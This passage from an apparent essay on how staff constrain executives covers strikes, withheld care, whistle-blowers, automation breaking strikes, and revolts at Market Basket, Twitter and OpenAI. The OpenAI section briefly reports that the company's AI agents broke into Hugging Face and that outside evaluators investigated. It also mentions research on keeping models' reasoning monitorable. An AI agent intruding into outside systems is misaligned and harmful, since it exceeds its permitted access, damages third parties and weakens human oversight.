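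*Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) compares New York hospitals during nurses' strikes with others nearby. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to return within 30 days. If 20 in every 1,000 patients would normally die, almost 24 would die during a strike. The strikes hardly changed how ill the patients were or how much treatment they received.

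Gruber and Kleiner's earlier draft (2010) covered 50 strikes at 43 hospitals and found that patients did no better where the hospital had hired replacement nurses. If hospitals hired replacements mainly for the strikes they expected to be worst, the replacements may have helped more than the comparison shows. But the finding fits the other evidence that keeping a workplace staffed does not maintain the quality of its work. The strikes did the most harm to patients whose conditions needed the most nursing.

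### Care that a contract cannot specify

An employment contract can set the hours, the wage and the number of tyres, but it cannot easily specify how carefully a worker should wrap a steel belt, and a court could not tell afterwards whether she had done it. Caterpillar's workers had to tighten bolts by the right amount, because a loose bolt fails to hold the parts together and an overtightened one can break. Supervisors could check some bolts, but checking all of them would take nearly as many supervisors as workers. Firms therefore rely on staff to take care when nobody is looking, and people who feel cheated can stop taking care without breaking any rule.

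Replacement workers can work the same hours but don't always work with the same care. Good nurses notice when a patient is getting worse or a colleague has made a mistake with a drug, partly because they know the ward and the people in it. William Newton, a retired Decatur tyre builder, thought it took two years to become good at the job. Replacements at Decatur also had to work with people who resented them, and making a tyre involves many workers.

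The harm from withheld effort takes time to appear. Claims against Firestone's tyres peaked when the tyres were around five years old. Caterpillar's machines fetched less when their first owners sold them. A hospital patient may die within days, but doctors can seldom say that a particular patient would have lived with a different nurse.

### Whether executives changed course

Under its 1996 contract, Firestone took back all the strikers, restored pension benefits and ended the rotating shifts, but it kept the 12-hour day and left wages about $1 an hour below those at its rival Goodyear. The defects cannot explain these concessions, because the company did not closely monitor its claims records for safety until July 2000. Bridgestone/Firestone lost more than half its market value in the four months after the tyre recall and replaced its top management, but the workers who made the tyres gained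 nothing from either. The company closed the Decatur plant in December 2001.

Caterpillar's managers had some warning, because a memo that reached the press showed that the manager of its plant in Aurora, Illinois, had described July 1992 as the worst month for quality that any Caterpillar plant had ever had. The company held out for nearly six more years, and the union then signed almost the same contract it had first rejected. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Caterpillar's prolonged dispute ends*, the union also accepted more use of temporary staff and an amnesty for some 4,000 members who had crossed picket lines.

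Mas calculated that Caterpillar probably gained financially by holding out. Poorer quality cost it at most $400 million, because buyers of the machines bore part of the loss, and the strikes cost it at most $970 million in sales. Caterpillar stood to save about $1.4 billion by paying less than the union's contract with the tractor maker John Deere would have required, assuming it kept that advantage permanently. The savings during the dispute itself were only about $500 million, so an executive who planned to retire within a few years might have found holding out much less worthwhile. None of these figures includes losses from customers who switched to another brand for good.

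The police slowdown could not change the binding award, although it might have made a town more generous next time. The four studies are good evidence that staff can do great harm by taking less care, but they measure harm to drivers, equipment buyers, residents and patients much better than they measure changes in executives' decisions. Harm that an executive doesn't expect cannot deter him, and harm that he discovers five years later may fall on his successor, so a strike is often a clearer threat even though it punishes him less.

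### Managers who were there first

Evidence on senior managers bears more directly on executives' own decisions. The 2013 version of *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* tests the optimal dissent model, in which a reluctant subordinate can improve a chief executive's decisions. The model's developers and Julien Sauvagnat calculated the share of top executives at large American companies who were independent, meaning they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took the job.

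As in the 2005 version, firms with fewer independent executives were less profitable. Their shareholders also did worse after large acquisitions. Both results held after Landier and colleagues allowed for board independence and other shareholder protections. The acquisition result is more useful because buying another company is usually the chief executive's idea, while profits depend on many things besides his decisions.

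But nobody assigned these managers at random. A chief executive who takes over a firm in trouble often brings in his own team, and the firm may then do badly because of the trouble. Able managers may leave a firm they expect to decline. Managers who joined earlier may also know the business better, and could improve decisions by giving good advice without resisting anyone. Arrival dates alone cannot separate these explanations.

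Later studies found related patterns using different tests. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2015) found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, at firms where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Connections through earlier jobs, universities or clubs had no significant effect, which suggests that people are reluctant to oppose whoever promoted them. *Internal Governance and Real Earnings Management* (Cheng, Lee and Shevlin, 2016) found that firms manipulated their operations less to improve reported profits when the chief executive's subordinates were further from retirement and better paid relative to the chief executive. That fits the idea that a deputy who expects to lead the firm protects its future. In both studies, firms chose their own managers, so other differences between the firms could explain the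 results.

### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the markets. Journalists and industry regulators exposed about 13% each.

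Employees had the best information about fraud but often suffered for exposing it. Of the employees named as whistle-blowers, 82% said that they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards made employees more likely to report fraud. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, and this matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in others.

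These shares cover only frauds that somebody exposed. In later work, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are exposed in normal times, so at most firms that cheat, no employee successfully reports it. The data also leave out frauds that an accountant prevented by refusing to make the entry. As evidence of staff power, the 17% could be too low or too high, but it directly measures disclosures that executives would have preferred to prevent.

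### Careless work without a grievance

Police officers who make fewer arrests after losing a pay ruling are reacting to how they have been treated. The Decatur workers who made bad tyres before the strike and the Caterpillar workers who followed instructions to the letter were probably doing the same. An AI system that follows instructions receives no pay award, so it doesn't have that reason to withhold effort.

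Other causes of harm in these studies do not depend on resentment. A system that is new to a ward can miss what an experienced nurse would notice. A system ordered to meet a production target can pass a doubtful tyre, as a person with an awl did, and may be less likely to protest. Care is still hard to specify when AI does the work, since a firm can test a system only on the qualities it knows how to measure, and Decatur's tyres passed their test. Faults might also be harder to trace, because copies of one system could make the same mistake in every plant, whereas Krueger and Mas could compare Decatur with Wilson and Joliette because different people worked there.

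Faulty work by an AI system would cost the firm money and might injure its customers, but it would not give staff any influence over the executive. He could respond by buying a better system or testing more. When the faults come from people he has treated badly, he can also fix them by treating those people better, which gives staff some power over him.

The same difference applies to independent managers and whistle-blowers. A new chief executive has to work with the finance director he inherits, at least for a while, but he can usually rewrite an inherited AI system's instructions on his first day unless the board controls them. A system's records of a fraud don't expose it until an outsider reads them.

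## Strikes after machines took over the work: telephones, oil refineries and newspapers

Firestone kept making tyres during its dispute by putting new people on the line, but the tyres were worse. Executives in telephones, oil refining and newspapers could keep operating more reliably because machines had taken over so much of the work that a few managers or new recruits could do the rest. Strikes that had once stopped these businesses hardly interrupted them.

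### The telephone network

In 1919, operators connected nearly every telephone call in New England by plugging cords into a switchboard. The federal government had taken control of the telephone companies during the war, and according to Mass Moments, the postmaster general refused for six months to discuss a new contract. On 15 April, about 8,000 operators walked out in every New England state except Connecticut. Hunter (1919) wrote in *The Telephone Strike*, a union magazine article, that the telephone system was dead for six days apart from emergency lines for police and fire. Within about a week, management agreed to raise pay and improve working conditions.

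Four years later the operators struck again and lost, and by 1938 their union had disappeared, according to WGBH (2016). AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, had barely begun to install dial telephones in 1923, so machines were probably not the main reason the operators lost.

An automatic switch connects a call when the caller dials, without an operator. The technology dated from the 1880s, but Bell did not reply when the inventor Almon Strowger offered to sell it his system, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve. Bell's managers thought operators gave more flexible service, and they disliked making customers do the work. AT&T began converting its exchanges only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish.

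Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how much else depended on the operators, who at one time made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Operators also did jobs such as recording the details of long-distance calls for billing and helping callers who had the wrong number, and AT&T had to find another way to do each of these when it replaced them. Fear of strikes may have played a part, since AT&T started converting while operators were organizing. But if its main aim had been to break a union, it would probably have moved faster.

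By 1968 most Americans dialled their own calls. When 200,000 members of the Communications Workers of America struck 20 Bell companies that April, Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns. One union negotiator in New York had no trouble dialling his president in Washington. Managers and office staff in 40 states worked the switchboards, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Phone Strike Still On*. Service was worse where callers still needed a person, and strikers in Washington disrupted long-distance calls and directory enquiries. Most strikers went back after about two and a half weeks with a new three-year contract.

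In August 1983 nearly 700,000 Bell employees walked out for 22 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *US phone union hopes for new strike talks soon* reported that dialled calls went through smoothly, while people who wanted an operator had to wait. Cabins (2010), who sides with the strikers in *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!*, says that machines handled 97% of basic service and that Bell could call on 250,000 managers. Managers worked as operators, linemen and clerks, commonly 12 hours a day, six days a week.

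One of those managers, writing in POTs and PANs' *Telecom Strikes*, took a call about a heart attack without knowing that three neighbouring towns had different emergency systems. He guessed wrong and spent ten minutes trying all three before a dispatcher would send an ambulance. His colleagues outdoors were repairing lines during the thunderstorm season, and their backlog grew every day, so a longer strike would have hurt Bell more, though most customers noticed little in the first three weeks.

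The strikers won raises worth about 16.4% over three years, and AT&T dropped its demand that they pay up to a quarter of their basic medical costs. Instead of guaranteeing their jobs, AT&T set up a retraining fund, which Cabins puts at $31 million and The Christian Science Monitor at $36 million. Cabins thinks the strikers had more leverage in the offices than on the switchboards. AT&T was due to break up in January 1984, and hundreds of thousands of typists and data clerks had stopped processing the paperwork.

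After the break-up, 155,000 AT&T employees struck for four weeks in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T appears to hold upper hand in labor dispute* reports that about 90% of long-distance calls needed no operator, and that the company sent more than 10,000 managers to replace 36,000 operators on the rest. The strikers won some job security and an 8% raise over three years, half the 1983 raise, although inflation was also lower.

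When Pacific Bell's staff went on strike in 1989, a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that "fortunately a lot of managers did these jobs before they became managers". A company that automated those jobs a generation ago will have fewer managers who have done them.

### Oil refineries

A refinery is slow and dangerous to shut down and restart, so refinery workers once had a powerful threat. Priest (2018), in *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines*, traces how they lost it on the American Gulf Coast. In the 1950s, remote controls, computers and better sensors cut the number of valves and gauges that somebody had to check by hand. Managers then discovered that they could run the units without the union:

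| Strike | Production | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1945, whole industry | Refineries shut, and President Truman authorized the Navy to seize them | 18% raise |
| 1952, whole industry, one month | A third of US capacity shut | 15% raise |
| 1959, Standard Oil of Indiana, 191 days | Engineers, clerks and supervisors restarted several units | Company could assign some work across craft lines |
| 1961–62, Gulf Oil, Port Arthur, six weeks | 600 supervisors and technical staff ran part of the plant | Company could use contractors for much of the maintenance |
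| 1962–63, Shell, three sites, up to a year | Near capacity within three months, with half the usual number of people | Job cuts and looser work rules |

On 19 August 1962, about 5,200 Shell workers in Texas, Louisiana and Illinois went on strike over layoffs, contractors and rules about who could do which job. Shell gave safety training to engineers, accountants, secretaries and researchers, who then worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. On the seventeenth day, the president of Shell (1962) wrote that the restart was possible "only because of the loyalty and hard work" of these employees. The company also cut advertising and postponed some exploration drilling to save cash.

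In October Shell gave nearly 200 Houston supervisors a steak dinner and announced in its newsletter that the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol, was processing a record 60,000 barrels a day. Union officials suspected that Shell was exaggerating, and the newsletter was not a neutral source, since it was meant to keep up morale. Even so, the Houston workers stayed out for almost a year without forcing Shell to give in. Shell then used severance pay and early retirement to cut about 890 jobs across the three sites.

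American law helped companies replace strikers. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let companies keep supervisors out of a union's bargaining unit, and oil companies classified as many employees as they could as supervisors. These employees had no union to call them out on strike, so the companies could use them to do the strikers' work.

Refinery workers could still win higher pay by striking. Avakian, who supported the strikers, reports in *Strike Against Imperialism* that an eight-week strike at Standard Oil's refinery in Richmond, California, in 1969 raised the company's first wage offer by 20 cents and saved the jobs of three pickets. Refinery workers had much less success in gaining a say in how companies ran their plants. In 1973 many oil companies agreed to joint committees on health and safety, but Shell refused because outside arbitrators could have used the committees to set staffing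 levels. After about four months on strike, the union accepted committees that could only advise.

### Wapping

Newspaper printers had strong bargaining power because publishers couldn't sell a paper a day late. In London their unions also had a large say over who worked in the print rooms and how many people each job needed. Typesetters retyped the journalists' copy on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal. By the 1980s computers let journalists enter the text themselves, but the unions had kept most national papers from using them that way.

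Rupert Murdoch's News International built a new plant at Wapping, in east London, saying it was for a new evening paper. In January 1986 talks about working conditions there broke down, and about 5,500 print workers went on strike. British law at the time let an employer dismiss strikers if it dismissed all of them, and News International dismissed them all. It moved *The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *The Sun* and the *News of the World* to Wapping almost overnight. By a widely repeated count, fewer than 700 people there did printing work that had once taken several thousand.

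The electricians' union had helped recruit most of those people, many of them in Southampton, well away from London's printers. The computers replaced the typesetters, but the presses still needed crews, and the company could now decide how many people to put on them.

No machine could write the papers, so News International offered its journalists an extra £2,000 a year and private health insurance if they moved to Wapping, and threatened to dismiss them if they didn't. Their union told them to stay away. Most went anyway, though the vote at *The Sunday Times* was close, and a small group refused.

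The papers also had to reach the shops. They had mostly travelled by rail, where union members might have refused to handle them, so News International hired lorries from the haulage company TNT. The drivers' union told them not to cross the picket line, but most did, and large numbers of police kept the road open. One of the print unions asked workers at newspaper wholesalers to boycott the papers. This was unlawful under recent legislation, and a court seized the union's funds.

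The journalists or the drivers could probably have stopped the papers for at least some days, and an early stoppage might have changed the outcome. But News International published throughout the 54-week dispute. In February 1987 the unions settled for redundancy payments, and the printers did not get their jobs back.

*The Washington Post* had defeated its press operators in 1975–76 with similar help. More than 500 of its journalists refused to support the strike, and the paper hired replacements two months into the walkout.

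### Do firms automate to escape their staff?

News International plainly designed Wapping to get round the print unions, and mill owners near Manchester had tried something similar in the 1820s. Tired of strikes by skilled spinners, they asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that would run itself, but the new machines still needed spinners. The historian William Lazonick found that the mills kept men in charge of the machines, and that these men recruited and supervised their own assistants. They went on to form one of the strongest unions in Victorian Britain.

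Giorgio Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation* (2023) compared industries across countries and found more industrial robots where labour institutions were friendlier to workers. The relationship was strongest in industries where much of the investment is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover it by selling what it built. Once the owners of an oil refinery have paid for it, for example, workers who can shut it down can demand a share of what it earns, which economists call a hold-up. A firm that expects a hold-up has a reason to buy machines that work without those workers.

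These countries differ in many ways besides their labour laws, so the evidence is only suggestive. Strong unions also raise wages, and expensive labour is a reason to automate even without strikes. The link with sunk investment is better evidence that firms automate because they fear disruption, since high wages alone would not obviously produce that link.

Hold-ups can also discourage investment. If a union can claim part of what a new machine earns, the firm may not buy it. Barry Hirsch's review of American studies found that unionized firms tended to invest less in equipment and research than similar firms without unions. Both effects are plausible, and which one occurs may depend on whether supervisors can run the new machine, because a union can shut down more equipment when only its members can operate it.

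Priest doubts that unions directly caused automation in refineries, because it had been advancing since the First World War, before most refineries had strong unions. Standard Oil of Indiana tried running its units with supervisors after its workers walked out. Executives there seem to have bought the technology mainly to save money and then found that it weakened strikes, whereas Murdoch planned for a strike from the start. In both cases the staff lost power, so workers can judge how exposed they are by what the machines can do and who can run them, whatever the executive's motive.

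### The people who still had to cooperate

Bell needed its managers to run its switchboards in 1983. Shell needed its engineers and office staff, and News International needed electricians, journalists and drivers. Each group was much smaller than the workforce it replaced, and the employer had chosen its members, or set them apart from other workers, in a way that made them unlikely to refuse. The same was true of the supervisors who ran the control towers in 1981.

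Loyalty only partly explains this cooperation. Supervisors at Bell and Shell had careers to protect, and American law gave them little protection if they refused. The journalists at Wapping had to choose between a raise and dismissal. Some who cooperated resented it. Cabins reports that after weeks of long shifts, Bell managers in the San Francisco area grumbled about forming their own union. If they had, the next strike might have been much harder for Bell to survive.

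With fewer people to depend on, an executive in this position depends more on each one. By Emerson's reasoning, those people could have demanded a lot. The journalists got a raise, but there is little sign that any of these groups used its position to change the executive's goals.

### Why AI may be different

These machines did fixed tasks. An automatic switch connected every call the same way, but it could not work out which town's ambulance service to ring. A refinery's instruments could hold a temperature steady, but someone had to decide what to do when a unit behaved unexpectedly. Supervisors did what the machines could not, and no machine in these histories could have replaced them.

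An AI system that follows instructions might do part of that remaining work, such as answering callers, processing the paperwork for a company's break-up, or suggesting why a unit is overheating. An executive might then need even fewer loyal people than Shell or Bell did. These histories show that executives could defeat a strike when machines did most of the work and loyal people did the rest, but they are poor evidence of what happens when machines do most of the supervisors' work too.

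The comparison can also make AI look more capable than it is. Telephone switches and refinery controls had run for years before the strikes, and during the strikes they did their usual tasks. An AI system that took over strikers' work at short notice would face cases it had never been tried on. It would also need other machinery to drive TNT's lorries or repair a telephone line in a storm. AT&T's slow conversion suggests that even when the technology is ready, a firm may need years to rearrange everything that depends on the people it wants to replace.

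Bell's managers could take over the switchboards partly because some of them had once been operators. If AI systems do the junior work, future managers may never learn it. An executive could then get through a strike easily but have nobody to step in when the system failed.

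## Staff revolts over who runs a firm: Market Basket, Twitter and OpenAI

The strikers at Bell, Shell and Wapping wanted better terms or to keep their jobs. In 2014 the staff of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, stopped work to get their dismissed chief executive back, and they succeeded. OpenAI's staff got theirs back in 2023 by threatening to resign. At Twitter, by contrast, most of the staff left or lost their jobs within months of a change of owner, and the new owner carried on without them.

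### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket is a family-owned grocery chain in New England. Arthur T. Demoulas became its chief executive in 2008. He kept prices low and shared profits with the staff, but he saw little need for a board and told his directors that the company had only one boss. In June 2014 a relative switched sides in an old family quarrel, which gave Demoulas's cousins a majority of the shares. According to *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge's ruling on a later stage of the quarrel, the cousins' directors dismissed him for withholding information from the board.

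In July, warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering fresh food. Managers and office staff joined them, customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company fired eight of the organizers and advertised for replacements, but new cashiers could do little without food to sell. One director later testified that all the stores eventually closed, though news reports at the time mostly described open stores with bare shelves. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. In August, the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas and his three sisters for $1.6 billion, and he got his job back.

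The staff withheld their labour and refused to accept the new managers as legitimate. Neither action could make Demoulas chief executive again while his cousins owned most of the company. The walkout worked because he was offering to buy their shares, which were losing value every week.

It is also unclear how far the staff acted on their own. Demoulas denied any part in the revolt, but Laster found that he had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the cousins fired him. Many employees had their own reasons to act, since they liked the profit-sharing and distrusted the new owners. The case is good evidence that an executive with loyal staff can defeat a board. It is much weaker evidence on whether staff can restrain an executive, because they brought back one who disliked such limits.

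### The second dismissal

By 2025 the sisters held about 60% of the company and Demoulas 28%. He had shut them out of its affairs, and they had gradually put three outside directors on the five-member board. That spring the directors heard rumours that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They suspended him and several of his managers in May, and dismissed him in September. Laster upheld both decisions in April 2026. He ruled that the directors had good reason to fear a walkout, not that anyone had planned one. In CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*, Demoulas's spokesperson calls the board's investigation a cover for a hostile takeover.

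No stoppage like that of 2014 followed, probably for three reasons:

- The board acted first. In 2014 the company sacked the organizers after the warehouse had stopped. In 2025 the directors removed the likely organizers before anyone had walked out, and Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas’ ousting was valid, judge rules* reports that the company barred two of them from its property.
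- Staff had less to fear from the change. The interim chief executive, Don Mulligan, had been the chief financial officer for 26 years, and the board promised to keep the profit-sharing and the low prices.
- The owners were not looking for a way out. One director had noted privately that an outside investor was unlikely to put up $1.2 billion for one family's share while the family was still feuding. A walkout could have cost the sisters a great deal, but there was no obvious deal that would have put their brother back in charge.

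Two episodes at one company are too few to show which reason mattered most. But the first walkout clearly affected the second dispute. The directors remembered it, and their fear of another gave them a reason to suspend Demoulas and his allies sooner rather than leave him in place.

### Twitter after October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees a week later. In mid-November he gave the rest about a day to commit to an "extremely hardcore" way of working or leave with three months' pay. Hundreds left, or more than a thousand by some counts. Many users expected the site to collapse and posted farewells. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that the staff had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

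The site stayed up, even during the football World Cup, which began three days after the deadline. But several things went wrong in the first nine months:

- In November Musk let anyone buy the check mark that had identified genuine accounts. Safety staff had reportedly warned him that people would use it to impersonate others. A fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free, and Musk suspended the scheme within days.
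- In March 2023 links and images stopped working for a time after a small change to the software, which a single engineer was reportedly handling.
- In July 2023 Musk limited how many posts each person could read in a day. The same month he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson reports that in December 2022 Twitter's managers said it would take six to nine months to move the servers out of a data centre in Sacramento. Musk went there at Christmas with a few helpers and moved hundreds of racks within days. Twitter was then unstable for about two months, because much of its software relied on the Sacramento servers being there. Musk later called the shutdown a mistake. His staff had either overstated how long the job would take or allowed time for a danger they had not explained, and he learned of the danger only after ignoring their estimate.

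Keeping a service running takes far fewer people than building it, at least for a while, because the software already contains years of its former engineers' work. People who expected Twitter to collapse within days had confused the two jobs. Musk had also underrated some of the staff he dismissed. He asked some of them to come back, and in 2023 he said that some should have stayed.

The fall in advertising is harder to interpret, because nobody can say how much of the revenue a larger staff would have saved. Most of the sales and safety staff who used to reassure advertisers had gone, but Musk's posts and his looser rules on content also drove advertisers away.

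Twitter's staff withheld their labour, but they resigned one by one and made no demand that Musk could grant. He had also invited them to go, much as Hirschman's comfortable monopolist encourages critics to leave. The case is therefore weak evidence about organized refusal, but better evidence that executives seldom know how many people they need until they try to run the firm with fewer. An executive who never tries may overestimate for years how much he depends on his staff. Other executives can learn from Twitter's result without taking the same risk. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2023 that Musk's cuts had probably been good for the industry.

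### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an unusual structure in 2023. The board of a nonprofit controlled the company, and its duty was to humanity rather than to investors. In November that year it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive:

- **Friday 17 November.** The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the president, as its chair, and he resigned that evening. Three senior researchers resigned too.
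- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab.
- **Monday 20 November.** Staff signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal as a director.
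- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late in the evening the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on.

About 95% of the staff signed the letter, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. They were threatening to withhold labour, and the Microsoft offer made the threat believable. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and a Microsoft executive then promised to match their pay. In the game based on Hirschman's theory, these promises raised the value of leaving for all of them at once. Some employees later told reporters that few of them had wanted to work at Microsoft, but the board could not be sure of that.

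The staff were threatening to continue developing AI at Microsoft, which already had rights to use OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. If the board had held out, it would have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people did the same work for someone else. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission, a view that might have made it easier for the board to resist. But even a board that valued safety above the company's survival would have lost most of its influence over safety.

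The staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Shares normally discourage people from leaving a firm, but once most of an employee's colleagues were threatening to leave, her shares might soon be worthless whether she stayed or not. She therefore had a financial reason to sign even if she had no opinion of Altman. Loyalty, distrust of a board that had barely explained itself, and pressure from colleagues were also reasons to sign, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of what the staff thought of the board's complaint.

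Transformer notes that several employees known for their concerns about safety appear not to have signed the letter, including Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on the control of very capable AI, and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. (Leike did call on the board to resign.) The letter defeated the directors who were trying to hold Altman to account, and OpenAI then lost many of the employees most inclined to do so. By May 2024 eight of the safety-minded employees had left, including at least two who were dismissed for allegedly leaking information. Their departures made the remaining staff less likely to resist Altman on safety.

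### Exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He also refused to sign its exit agreement, which barred former employees from ever criticizing the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

In May the news site Vox published the terms, and within a week OpenAI told former employees it would not take away their vested shares and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, though Vox then found his signature on documents that allowed the company to cancel the shares.

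Kokotajlo and others used information as leverage. They first declined to sell their silence, then let outsiders see the agreements. This is one of the clearest wins for staff at OpenAI, because the company changed a written rule within days of the disclosure. But the people who forced the change had already resigned. OpenAI was also trying to recruit researchers, who could now see what they would have to sign when they left.

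### The president's political donations

Brockman returned to OpenAI with Altman. In 2025 he and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections). It backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and it said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees complained and, at a tense meeting in May, pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the committee.

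OpenAI replied on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Some employees welcomed the statement. Transformer points out that the statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the committee. The head of an affiliated group had also described OpenAI as one of his funders, but both OpenAI and the committee deny that it was.

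Ten days later Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only at the end of September, when the New York Times obtained the message. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a rival committee, credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Brockman mentioned the effect on colleagues, which supports the view that staff pressure mattered. But Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, before the May meeting, so he may already have been having doubts.

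OpenAI's staff told senior executives that they did not accept the politics of its president, Greg Brockman, as the company's, and in July some of them promised more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. There is no report of a threat to strike or resign. The concession was also limited, because Brockman did not ask for his first $25 million back, and Leading the Future had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

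OpenAI's change of position on an Illinois bill is less famous but may have mattered more. The company had supported the bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. After employees expressed disappointment, it dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, which passed. Transformer reports this sequence but does not establish that the staff caused the change.

### Three dismissals in 2026

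Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had publicly criticized the company or the speed of AI development, and Wang had coined the word "pacing", which a petition to slow AI development adopted. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had let investigate the attack.

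In September a news site published details of how OpenAI's newest model worked, and the company began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

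OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own account. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that they had never dismissed anyone for that. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also said it had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled, because it generally keeps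 personnel matters private.

The researchers deny sharing any confidential information. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each answer a different charge:

- Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that he followed the rules as they stood while the company was still writing them.
- Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. He says that board members and executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
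- Wang says that she had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has told reporters that the access itself was not the problem.

All three say they did not leak to the news site, and Greenblatt says he didn't either. Korbak adds that he got no details and nothing in writing.

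Outsiders cannot settle this from the published evidence. The researchers' account is more specific, but they can talk freely about themselves, whereas a company that keeps personnel matters private will look vague whether or not its account is true. OpenAI could also have had a real breach to punish and still have been readier to punish critics than other staff. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make others more cautious. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI's statement does not tell staff exactly what the three did, which makes it hard to know what to avoid.

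The dispute is over information, which is what staff at an AI company can most easily give outsiders and what the company most wants to control. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, says it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee could therefore warn Apollo without the public learning of it.

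### Which cases reporters hear about

We know about these stories because they involved famous people, a public collapse, a court case or a leak. If nobody had passed Brockman's message to a newspaper, his decision not to give the second $25 million would have looked like an ordinary change of plan.

Failed protests can go unreported for years too. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter who say staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The warnings became news in 2026 only after the company found a recording device in an executive conference room and the authorities charged one of its engineers with planting it.

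In August 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the device, a senior executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Years of complaints may have contributed, but so may the attack on Hugging Face a month earlier, and the record would look the same whichever was the cause.

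## Staff objections to what technology firms build: Google and the AI companies

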